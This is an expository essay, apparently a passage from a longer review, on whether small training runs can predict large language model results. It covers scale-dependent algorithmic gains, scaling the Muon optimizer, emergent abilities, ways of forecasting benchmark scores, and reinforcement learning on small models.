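The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is how many times as much computation the old method needs to match it. If a new optimizer reaches some loss with 10¹⁹ FLOP and the old one needs 2 × 10¹⁹, the gain is 2. If the gain is 2 at every run size, a researcher can measure it once, on the smallest model that trains properly. If the gain changes with run size, the method is a scale-dependent improvement, and measuring it at only one size can be badly misleading.

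Suppose two methods reach the same loss with computation C₀. Above the irreducible error, the old method's loss falls as C^(−0.05) and the new method's as C^(−0.06). When the new method uses computation C, the old one needs an amount C′ to match it, where

(C′/C₀)^0.05 = (C/C₀)^0.06

This gives C′/C₀ = (C/C₀)^1.2, so the gain, C′/C, is (C/C₀)^0.2.

| Computation used by the new method | Gain | Its loss above the irreducible error, compared with the old method's |
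|---|---|---|
| C₀/1,000 | 0.25 | 7% higher |
| C₀ | 1 | equal |
| 10 × C₀ | 1.6 | 2% lower |
| 1,000 × C₀ | 4 | 7% lower |
| 100,000 × C₀ | 10 | 11% lower |

A difference of 0.01 between the exponents becomes a tenfold saving in computation after five orders of magnitude. But at C₀/1,000 the new method seems to waste three quarters of its computation, and a researcher who tested it only there would drop it. A researcher who also tested it at C₀/100 and C₀/10 would see the excess loss shrink from 7% to 5% to 2%, and might guess that the two methods' losses were about to cross. Bad tuning can easily hide differences that small.

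### How much past progress depended on scale?

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had cut the computation needed to reach a given pretraining loss by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find which inventions produced that gain. They replaced parts of a modern 3.6-million-parameter transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more computation the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. A model with that loss is very poor, typically giving the correct token a probability of 0.5%.

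None of the parts gave a gain as large as a factor of two. Moving the normalization layers in front of each block gave a factor of 1.87, and replacing plain gradient descent with AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay, gave 1.67. Rotary encoding, which marks a token's position by rotating some of the model's internal values, gave 1.44. A newer activation function gave 1.17, and the choice of learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

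Together the parts were worth even less than these figures suggest. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four of them at once, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, not the 3.55 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. They compare this to a Model T engine, which might run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T. An old part can look worse than it was because everything around it has changed. The combined gain from training ingredients developed separately is therefore likely to be smaller than the product of their separate gains.

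With every tested change included, the modern transformer had a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, the kind of network most language models used before 2017. (An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward.) Adding published estimates for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts raised the gain to about 76-fold, still far below 22,000-fold. (In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many parallel subnetworks.)

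The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, which took eight older chips three days. The loss above the irreducible error fell as C^(−0.067) for the LSTMs and C^(−0.093) for the transformers. By the same algebra as before, the transformer's gain grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4 times for each tenfold increase in compute. The exponent was 0.089 for a transformer built in the 2017 style, so later refinements hardly changed it.

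The researchers extend these lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the size they assume for 2023. At that size, they attribute a 352-fold gain to the switch from LSTMs to transformers sized by Kaplan's rule. Changing to Hoffmann's rule multiplies that gain by 3.7, and improvements that do not depend on scale multiply it by another 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Because gains multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms, and the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the logarithm of the total.

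The share that depends on scale is much steadier than the total. An earlier abstract by Gundlach and colleagues gave a total of 6,930 for the same years, with close to 90% of the logarithm depending on scale. The total varies more because the LSTM runs stop below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so their results must be extrapolated across five orders of magnitude to reach the target. With the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, a 25% smaller difference between the two exponents lowers the total to 485, and a 25% larger one raises it to 35,860. Few people have tuned LSTMs carefully at several sizes, and better settings could narrow the difference.

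Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this extrapolation heroic and suggests that better data explains much of the progress. Leading models had improved over the previous year with little growth in training computation, which scale-dependent algorithms alone cannot explain. This is a fair objection to using the study to explain all progress, but it does not affect the measured difference between LSTMs and transformers, since both trained on the same text.

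The research group Forethought used an earlier version of the same work to compare efficiency gains with and without growth in training runs. According to its *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, efficiency rose by a factor of 21,400 between 2017 and 2025 with training runs growing as they actually did, doubling about every 7 months. If every run had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have risen by a factor of only 155, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of that smaller gain comes from the transformer.

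Forethought also thinks the study may understate the role of scale, because it counts mixture-of-experts as at most a twofold gain at every scale. One other study estimated the gain at 7 times for 10²² FLOP, and another at 20 times for 10²⁰ FLOP. Although the estimates differ, both studies found that the gain grows with computation.

Some gains shrink instead as scale increases. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training text helped small runs, but with enough computation it was best not to filter. A developer who chose a filter using small models could therefore discard text that would have helped the full-scale run.

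Steven Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training language models, gives a rougher estimate in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He guesses that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, excluding the transformer and the correction to Kaplan's rule, amount to less than a factor of 10, or about 30% a year. This includes factors of up to 3 for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5 for five smaller changes together, and 2 for whatever the literature has missed. Much of his estimate relies on Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, so it does not independently support their results.

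Byrnes checks his estimate against nanochat, a small open-source model by Andrej Karpathy. It matches the 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of tests and costs $73 to train, about 600 times less than GPT-2 did. Byrnes suggests that this saving could be the product of four factors: 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from fitting the software to the chips and 8 from better data. He chose these numbers to show that his view was possible, and others would fit equally well. Even so, somebody working at small scale can gain a good deal without any new learning algorithm.

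### Could small runs have found the big gains?

Henry Josephson argues that the largest advances needed a lot of computation to develop and validate. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), he describes tests on a model with 165 million parameters. Three improvements that he classes as independent of scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5, while those he classes as dependent on scale did nothing or made the model worse. However, the underlying paper, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), lists two models, of about 50 and 110 million parameters, and gives the 3.5 gain for the smaller one.

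| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

FlashAttention reorganises the calculation to suit the chip's memory. It doesn't reduce the FLOP, but it cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320. The last two rows list changes to attention, the part of a transformer that compares each token with earlier ones. Sparse attention skips most of the comparisons, and multi-query attention stores less information about each earlier token.

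The results are weak evidence for the division into two classes. The combined gain of the supposedly scale-independent changes fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. The two supposedly scale-dependent changes improved, but only from harmful to roughly neutral. Their reported gains in the larger model are also inconsistent with the reported losses, because both changes reached a lower minimum loss than the unmodified model, which by the paper's definition should make the gain at least 1. Every run stopped after 50,000 steps, although the full-size version of the model needs about 600,000 to converge.

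Sanderson and colleagues rely more on published results, from which they estimate a gain of 20 to 50 for the transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts. Both gains are much larger than any in their own tests. But researchers can discover an improvement without measuring its full value. The transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention all first appeared in papers whose experiments took around 10¹⁹ FLOP. One H800 at 30% utilisation can do that much computation in about nine hours, for roughly $19 in rent. A 10²⁶ FLOP run takes ten million times as much.

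The transformer's gain was also visible from the start. By Sanderson and colleagues' own figures, the smaller of the original transformers took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train and did at least as well at translation as an older system that took 7.7 × 10¹⁹. Gundlach's experiments show an advantage in far smaller runs. Epoch AI reads a gain of 6.3 from them at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. An H800 could in principle perform 10¹⁵ FLOP in about three seconds. So the most important scale-dependent improvement of the period was easy to detect on almost any hardware, though the small runs did not show that its gain would reach the hundreds.

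Multi-query attention is a different case because its main benefit comes when a model generates text, not during training. While generating, the model stores numbers, called keys and values, for every token so far. An ordinary transformer compares tokens in many parallel ways, called heads, each with its own keys and values. With multi-query attention, all the heads share one set.

The memory saved by sharing keys and values among attention heads can be calculated without training a large model. A model with 64 layers, 64 heads per layer and 128 numbers in each key and each value, stored at two bytes per number, needs about 2.1 megabytes per token for its keys and values. A text of 100,000 tokens therefore needs 210 gigabytes, which is more than an H800 can hold. If all the heads in each layer share one set of keys and values, this falls to 3.3 gigabytes.

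Sanderson and colleagues report that the original 2019 tests of multi-query attention also directly measured its benefit, with the time to produce each token of a translation falling from 46 microseconds to 3.8. Their own experiments measured only training loss, which the method was never likely to improve. Training runs are still needed to find out how much quality a model loses by sharing keys and values, because arithmetic can't be used to predict it. Byrnes notes that later designs recovered most of the lost quality while keeping the memory saving.

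Developers of large models combine test runs with calculation. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, had to choose between 64 and 128 attention heads for Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports that doubling the heads lowered the loss by only 0.5% to 1.2% in test runs. The company calculated that 128 heads would require 83% more computation when the model was used on a text of 128,000 tokens, so it kept 64.

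The correction to Kaplan's rule is the best example of a gain that small runs seemed to hide. Gundlach and colleagues' formula for this gain assumes that Hoffmann's scaling law is true. By that formula, a developer who switched from Kaplan's rule would have gained nothing at 10¹⁹ FLOP, so comparing losses at that scale could not have exposed the mistake. The gain would have been 1.8 times at 10²¹ FLOP, about 7 times at 10²³ and about 130 times at 10²⁶.

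Byrnes suggests that the correction came late because it mattered little until runs became huge, and because finding it required many large runs. The first reason seems right, but the second is doubtful, because Porian and colleagues recovered Hoffmann's answer with small models by tracking the best model size instead of comparing the losses of the two rules. They did know what they were looking for. Still, a gain that is invisible in the loss can show up in another quantity that a small group can measure.

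These examples also make small runs look more reliable than they are, because they are all ideas that succeeded. A researcher who tries a hundred ideas on small models may find ten that help, and only large runs can show which of those still help in larger models. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Companies rarely publish these failures, so outsiders cannot tell how common they are.

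Small-scale tests may hide the benefit of reinforcement learning, because it can only reinforce successes that occur. If a small model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 1,000 attempts will contain no successes about 90% of the time. Forethought thinks it likely that the benefit of this training grows strongly with scale, but knows of no experiment that settles the question.

### Muon, from a speed contest to a trillion parameters

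Keller Jordan and other hobbyists developed the optimizer Muon in 2024, largely through an online contest to train a 124-million-parameter model to a set loss as fast as possible on eight chips. Moonshot then adapted it for much larger runs and published the problems it encountered. Muon is now used to train some of the largest open models.

AdamW adjusts each parameter using that parameter's own recent gradients, while Muon updates a whole matrix of weights together. Muon first averages the recent gradients into a matrix M, which can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V describe a set of directions and Σ holds the strength of each. A few directions are usually much stronger than the rest. Muon discards Σ and uses UVᵀ, which gives every direction equal strength. Computing UVᵀ exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates it with five rounds of matrix multiplication.

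The Muon optimizer's advantage over AdamW began to shrink at larger model sizes. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025), the Moonshot team traced this to weights and layer outputs that kept growing until they were too large for the chips' 16-bit number format to represent precisely. The team fixed this by adding weight decay, which AdamW already had. They tested the change on an 800-million-parameter model with 100 billion tokens, about five times the usual amount for that size. Muon without weight decay learned faster at first but later fell behind the version with weight decay, which also finished ahead of AdamW.

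This fault appeared as model size and training length increased, but seeing it did not require a huge run. The 800-million-parameter test used about 4.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which would cost roughly $900 on rented H800s. A hobbyist could afford that once, though probably not for every idea. A contest to finish training as quickly as possible would not have revealed the fault.

Another problem with Muon could be solved mathematically. Liu and colleagues proved that the typical size of Muon's change to a weight is 1/√n, where n is the longer side of the matrix. A matrix with a side of 8,192 therefore gets changes 2.8 times smaller than one with a side of 1,024, so a wide model learns too slowly in some layers. Multiplying each change by 0.2√n makes the typical size the same for matrices of any shape and close to that of AdamW's changes. Developers can then reuse the learning rate and weight decay they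 tuned for AdamW.

With both corrections, Muon matched AdamW using about 52% of the training FLOP, a 1.9-fold gain in compute efficiency. Liu and colleagues then trained Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters out of 16 billion, on 5.7 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, that took about 10²³ FLOP, about 200 times as much as the weight-decay test.

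The next fault was in attention. A transformer decides how much one token should draw on another by multiplying a query from the first by a key from the second. It then converts the results, called logits, into shares that add up to 1. If one logit is much larger than the others, a single token takes nearly the whole share, and training can become unstable. The Kimi Team reports that in a test model with 9 billion active parameters out of 53 billion, the largest logits quickly passed 1,000. At that level, runs usually show sudden jumps in the loss and occasionally fail.

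A standard remedy for overly large attention logits is to normalise the queries and keys, but that did not work with Kimi K2's memory-saving form of attention, which never builds the keys in full when the model is in use. The optimizer and the attention design were each sound, but the team had to invent a new remedy, QK-Clip, to use them together. After each training step, the program checks the largest logit in each head. If it is above 100, the program shrinks the weights that produce the queries and keys. In the simplest form, if the largest logit is 400, the program halves both sets of weights, which brings the logit back to 100.

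Kimi K2 then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without any jumps in the loss. It has 32 billion active parameters, so this training took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The logits stayed at the limit of 100 early on, then fell to a normal range on their own after about 30% of the steps. Other companies have since adopted Muon. DeepSeek-V4 uses it with nearly the same scaling, 0.18 instead of 0.2, according to *MeqMuon* (2026).

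*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) looked for the attention fault in a small model and did not find it, but that model normalised its attention, so its size may not be the reason. *Musec* (2026) found that Muon fails even in very small models when the learning rate is high enough. This suggests stress-testing a small model by training it under harsher conditions than the real run to see what breaks.

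A stress test may cause a different fault from the one it is meant to reproduce. In the *Musec* experiments, Muon with QK-Clip also failed at the highest learning rate in two of the small models, although QK-Clip had been enough for Kimi K2. So the high learning rate probably caused a different fault, at least in part. To be confident of seeing the original fault, a group would need something like Moonshot's 53-billion-parameter test. The parameters alone take up 106 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than one H800 can hold. Training the model on even 100 billion tokens would cost about $10,000.

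### Agents that search on small models

Karpathy's autoresearch project, released in March 2026, uses an AI agent to search for improvements. The agent edits nanochat's training code, trains a small model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the loss on unseen text has fallen. It can run about a hundred of these experiments in a night on one chip.

Karpathy left this running for about two days on a 12-layer model and got around 20 changes that helped. He reported that all of them still worked when he moved them to a 24-layer model. Together they cut the time nanochat needs to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80 on a machine with eight chips, making training about 1.12 times as fast. Karpathy had already tuned the code by hand, so even a small gain is respectable.

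The result supports developing recipes on small models, but only over a small range of scale. The larger run took roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the changes would have to hold over another seven orders of magnitude to help the largest models. The twenty changes add up to 12%, or about half a percent each, which is much less than the gain from a new optimizer such as Muon.

Five-minute runs favour changes that help early in training. In the test by Liu and colleagues, Muon was ahead early on without weight decay, so a search of this kind might well have rejected the weight decay that Muon needed later. Longer runs would reduce the problem, but the agent could then try fewer ideas. A sensible compromise would be to retest the successful changes at two or three larger sizes and drop any whose gain shrinks steadily as size increases.

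### Faults that one machine cannot show

In a full-scale run, no chip holds the whole model. The Kimi Team needed about 6 terabytes of memory to store Kimi K2's parameters and the accumulated adjustments to them, so it spread the model over groups of 256 chips. Different chips held different layers and experts and had to exchange results constantly. If one link is slow, the other chips wait, and if a program divides the work wrongly, the model can train badly without any error message. A developer can use eight chips in one machine to test whether the code is correct, but not how it will perform at full scale, because links between machines are much slower than links within one.

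Muon is harder to split across chips than AdamW. AdamW can update each parameter separately, so developers can divide its work among chips however they like. Muon needs the complete matrix, so chips holding pieces of it must first collect the rest. Liu and colleagues wrote a distributed version to limit this extra communication. Muon needs none of it on a single chip, so someone who tests only there might conclude that a method is fast when it would be slow on a cluster.

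In this case the slowdown was manageable. NVIDIA measured Kimi K2's training speed on 256 of its newest chips, using software it had written for the purpose. Each chip did 1,029 trillion useful operations a second with Muon and 1,051 trillion with AdamW, a difference of about 2%. NVIDIA sells the chips and has an interest in good figures, but a slowdown several times larger would still leave most of Muon's gain.

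Hardware failures are rare on one machine but routine in a large run. Suppose each chip fails once in five years on average. A machine with eight chips would then have a failure about every seven and a half months, while a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every 26 minutes. Developers of a large run need software that saves the model often, replaces the failed part and restarts within minutes. A small group can test this software by switching off chips on purpose, but it cannot easily reproduce the fault of a chip that keeps running and occasionally returns a wrong number. Those wrong numbers can cause the same jump in the loss as a bad optimizer.

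## Which abilities appear only in large or heavily trained models?

Developers want to know what a finished model will be able to do, but small models lack some of the abilities that matter most. Part of this gap comes from harsh scoring and disappears with a finer measure. The rest seems real, but it depends more on the amount of training computation than on the number of parameters. Some small models can now do things that required 175 billion parameters in 2020, usually because their developers trained them on trillions of tokens or on the answers of a much larger model.

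### The claim that abilities emerge

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They collected published results in which scores stayed near chance while training computation grew by orders of magnitude, then rose well above chance. Most of the tests were few-shot, meaning the prompt contained a few solved examples and the model had to solve one more. The table gives some of their cases, and the last column adds what the same computation would cost today on H800 chips at $2 an hour and 30% utilisation.

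| Ability | First model to show it | Parameters | Training FLOP | Rent today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 8-digit numbers with written working, after fine-tuning | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ | $170 |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | $43,000 |
| Gaining from written reasoning on maths word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ | $240,000 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | $580,000 |
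| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | $4.7 million |

The last row shows that people who work only with small models can mistake too little training for a design flaw. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on this test. Its developers reasonably suspected the design, which reads text in one direction only, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google later trained PaLM, which also reads in one direction, with about eight times as much computation, and it beat chance.

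Some training methods also helped only at large scale. Fine-tuning on written instructions improved performance on unfamiliar tasks only in models trained with around 10²³ FLOP. It made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at those tasks, so a developer who tested it on an 8-billion-parameter model would have dropped it.

These thresholds depend on the training methods used at the time. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, perhaps because PaLM had better data. Another group soon made instruction fine-tuning work in an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. So the size of the first model to show an ability is only an upper limit on the size that ability requires.

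### The scoring objection

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from how answers were scored. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability q, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability q¹⁰.

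| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily while the all-or-nothing score rises from near zero to near perfect. A test with few questions exaggerates the effect. A model with 60% accuracy per token gets 0.6% of ten-token answers fully right, so on a test of 100 questions it scores zero more than half the time and seems to lack the ability.

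To test this, the researchers had models from the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. The ability appeared suddenly at the largest sizes when they gave credit only for fully correct answers. They then rescored the same outputs by how many tokens had to be changed, added or deleted to correct each answer, and performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even the smallest models gave fully correct answers more often than chance.

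They also examined a published list of emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the cases used a score that gave credit either for matching the right answer exactly or for giving the correct option the highest probability. The search itself could also produce some false cases, because about 220 tasks, 40 scores and 10 model families make some 88,000 combinations (the paper's figure is nearer a million), and a few would show a jump by luck.

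The objection is encouraging for researchers with little hardware, because if the underlying accuracy improves smoothly, they can learn about a large model from small ones by measuring accuracy finely enough. For example, they can have a small model attempt each problem thousands of times, which can distinguish a success rate of 0.1% from zero. OpenAI used a related measure, the average logarithm of the pass rate, to forecast GPT-4's score on a programming test from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. A behaviour may show a threshold in one score but not in another. This qualifies the claim by König and colleagues, true by definition, that nobody can study an emergent behaviour with models below its threshold.

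### Why some jumps remain

The jump matters to users even if the underlying improvement is smooth, because someone who asks for a program needs all of it to work. At 99% accuracy per token, a program of 1,000 tokens would be entirely right about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9%, it would be right about once in three, so for practical purposes the ability appears between those two accuracies. Real programs are more forgiving, since many different texts would work and a model can test its program and repair it.

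The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but in long addition one wrong carry can make the digits that follow it wrong. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo accept that the assumption is false and use it as an approximation. They also say that their results do not rule out real emergence.

Some tasks have a hard limit that remains however they are scored. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve without a minimum number of layers. But this limit is on depth, so a narrow model with enough layers might solve the task with little compute.

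Sudden gains on multiple-choice exams are harder to explain as an effect of how answers are scored. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) scored models on MMLU by the probability they gave to the correct option, which can rise by any small amount. That probability stayed at chance for much of training and then began to rise, as accuracy did. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern on MMLU and on a test of common sense.

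Du and colleagues also explain how a smooth score can mislead. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used the Brier score to remove jumps from multiple-choice tests. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to each option, so lower is better. With four options, a model that gives 100% to one option picked at random scores 1.5 on average, while a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. A model could therefore halve its Brier score by becoming less confident, without learning any answers.

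### Loss as the threshold

Du and colleagues suggest defining emergence by pretraining loss instead of model size. By their definition, an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This fits the finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss do about equally well on tests.

Researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese text and tested copies saved during training. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two sets of school maths problems), all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then improved gradually. This threshold applies only to the researchers' tokenizer and mix of text, so another developer would have to find it again.

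The 1.5-billion-parameter model passed the threshold during a run of 3 trillion tokens. The full run used 2,000 tokens per parameter and 2.7 × 10²² FLOP, or about $50,000 of rented compute. Du and colleagues also trained 28 models of up to 6 billion parameters on at most 500 billion tokens each, and those models scored close to chance on the same four tests. A small model can therefore have these abilities, but only after a large training run.

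The scaling formula shows why using a smaller model does not reduce the compute needed to reach a threshold. With both of the formula's exponents equal to 0.3, the table shows what a smaller model needs to reach the same loss as a model whose size and data are in the best balance.

| Size of model | Tokens needed | Total computation |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 × | 1 × |
| One half | 2.4 × | 1.2 × |
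| One quarter | 11 × | 2.8 × |
| One tenth | 56 million × | 5.6 million × |

A model half the size can reach the loss threshold with a little more computation. One a tenth of the size effectively never can, because its limited number of parameters alone accounts for nearly all the loss the threshold allows. The exponents are illustrative, but any formula of this form implies a minimum model size. Better data or a better architecture can reduce the scale required, as has happened since 2022.

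### Forecasting an ability before it appears

If a developer's models all score at chance on a task, the developer has no trend to extrapolate. Snell and colleagues addressed this by fine-tuning models on examples of the task. The fine-tuned models rose above chance at a higher pretraining loss, which means earlier in pretraining, and using more examples moved that point earlier still.

They used saved copies of OpenLLaMA, an open model, with 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each copy on different amounts of data and found the loss at which scores began to rise for each amount. Then they fitted this curve:

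E = k × (log D)^α + C

Here D is the number of fine-tuning examples, E is the loss at which the ability appears, and k, α and C are constants fitted to the results. Setting D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast for a model without fine-tuning. They checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

On MMLU, the method worked with models trained with 4.3 times less computation than the first model to show the ability. The figure was 3.9 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, though one forecast between two successful ones failed. It was 2.3 on a grammar test and 1.9 on the common-sense test. Four times the computation is only enough to train a model about twice the size. The method cannot predict much further ahead, because a model that is far too weak stays at chance even after fine-tuning, which leaves no curve to fit.

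Snell and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true loss. That margin is generous, since the whole difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on OpenAI's own code was about 0.08, although losses on different texts are only loosely comparable. The researchers also applied the method to a hard programming test that Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters almost completely failed. They forecast that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion), but no such model existed to test the forecast.

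*Predicting Emergent Software Engineering Capabilities by Fine-tuning* later extended the approach to SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, and reports accurate forecasts from models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. This is useful for a developer about to double a model's size, but there is still no tested method for forecasting across a millionfold increase in computation.

### How many benchmarks follow a trend?

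Even when models score above chance, many scores do not improve predictably. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found that scores improved predictably as pretraining loss fell on only 18 (39%). On the rest, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped, scattered widely or showed no trend.

The pattern on a given test could also change with the set-up. On a common-sense test, scores rose and fell in one group's experiments but followed a clean trend in another's. The groups had used different prompts and numbers of answer choices, among other things. Switching the text used to measure loss from ordinary web text to computer code also changed which of two training collections seemed better for a question-answering test.

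The 39% may understate the share of abilities that are predictable in principle, since some tests probably showed no trend only because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. BoolQ, the set of yes-or-no questions that small models failed in the data experiments described earlier, showed no trend in one set of models but a visible one in a set with a wider range of losses.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, got much better results under controlled conditions. The team, at Apple, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted this law to each of twelve benchmarks:

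−log Q = A/C^α

Q is accuracy, adjusted so that chance counts as zero, C is training computation, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. The law resembles the scoring objection, because if the loss on each token falls as a power of computation and every token must be right, the logarithm of accuracy follows exactly this formula. With an illustrative α of 0.2, a model that scores 10% would reach 23% with ten times the computation and 40% with a hundred times. With a hundredth of the original computation it would score 0.3%, which would look like no ability.

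Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and forecast runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6, on GSM8K. They kept the training recipe fixed and left out runs that scored within 5 points of chance, because those were too noisy. Their result therefore applies once an ability is visible, and does not show when an ability still at chance will appear.

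A learned forecaster can handle more irregular curves. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on the published histories of many training runs. The network's inputs are a model's past scores and its probabilities for 256,000 separate tokens, because an average loss doesn't show which tokens improved. Across 66 tests, its average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the usual curve from loss to accuracy. It ranked competing models correctly 77% of the time, compared with about 64% for the usual curve.

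This forecaster runs on a laptop, and it worked on model families it had not seen in training. However, it needs data from the first fifth of a run to forecast the rest. A company could use it to stop a disappointing run early, but couldn't train a smaller model in place of that first fifth.

### Reinforcement learning on small models

Most of these forecasts concern pretraining, while much recent progress in reasoning has come from reinforcement learning. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), recent studies have found that models pretrained with similar amounts of computation can differ widely in ability after post-training. A small group can also try reinforcement learning by starting from a pretrained model that somebody else has published.

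In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, a model that had learned to write out long chains of reasoning, check them and change course. Its experimental forerunner, R1-Zero, learned this from rewards for correct answers, without examples of such reasoning. Within days Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley reproduced the effect in TinyZero. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The model learned to try combinations, check them and revise, for less than $30 of computing.

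Pan's group used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, and the replication stopped working below a certain size. The model with 1.5 billion parameters began to search and check its work, but the one with 0.5 billion just guessed and stopped. The smallest model probably succeeded too rarely for rewards to reinforce much.

The models that succeeded also took more compute to train than their size suggests. Alibaba reported a pretraining collection of 18 trillion tokens for Qwen2.5. If the 3-billion-parameter model went through all of it once, its pretraining took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, as much as GPT-3's, and would cost about $600,000 to repeat, whereas the $30 covered only the last step of training. Alibaba had also used larger models to write some of the training text, so even these base models had learned indirectly from larger ones.

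Models of the same size can gain different amounts from the same training. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) gave two 3-billion-parameter models the same reinforcement learning on the arithmetic game Countdown. Qwen2.5 reached about 60% accuracy and Meta's Llama 3.2 about 30%. Before this training, Qwen already checked its work and backtracked at times, while Llama rarely did. Llama caught up when the researchers fine-tuned it on examples of these behaviors before the reinforcement learning, even if the examples ended in wrong answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, wrote the examples.

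The cheap experiment showed that a base model's existing behaviors affect what it can learn from rewards, a finding that applies well beyond Countdown. It did not produce a general reasoner. Countdown's rules fit in one sentence and a program can check an answer instantly, so success at it is weak evidence of ability on tasks that need wide knowledge.

### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

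*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when given enough attempts. If a base model solves a problem 1% of the time, it has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. Training might raise that rate to 60%, making an unreliable ability useful without creating a new one.

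A team at NVIDIA reached a different conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, and it then solved some problems that it had failed in every attempt before the training. The result may therefore depend on how long the training lasts and how unfamiliar the tasks are. NVIDIA's starting model had already learned from R1's answers, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a small model could discover alone.

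In either case, pretraining seems to limit what rewards can achieve with little compute. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that the ability to reason without writing anything down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. A small group that adds reinforcement learning to a published model may improve its written reasoning a good deal, but should expect less change in what the model can work out without writing.

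### Forecasting reinforcement learning

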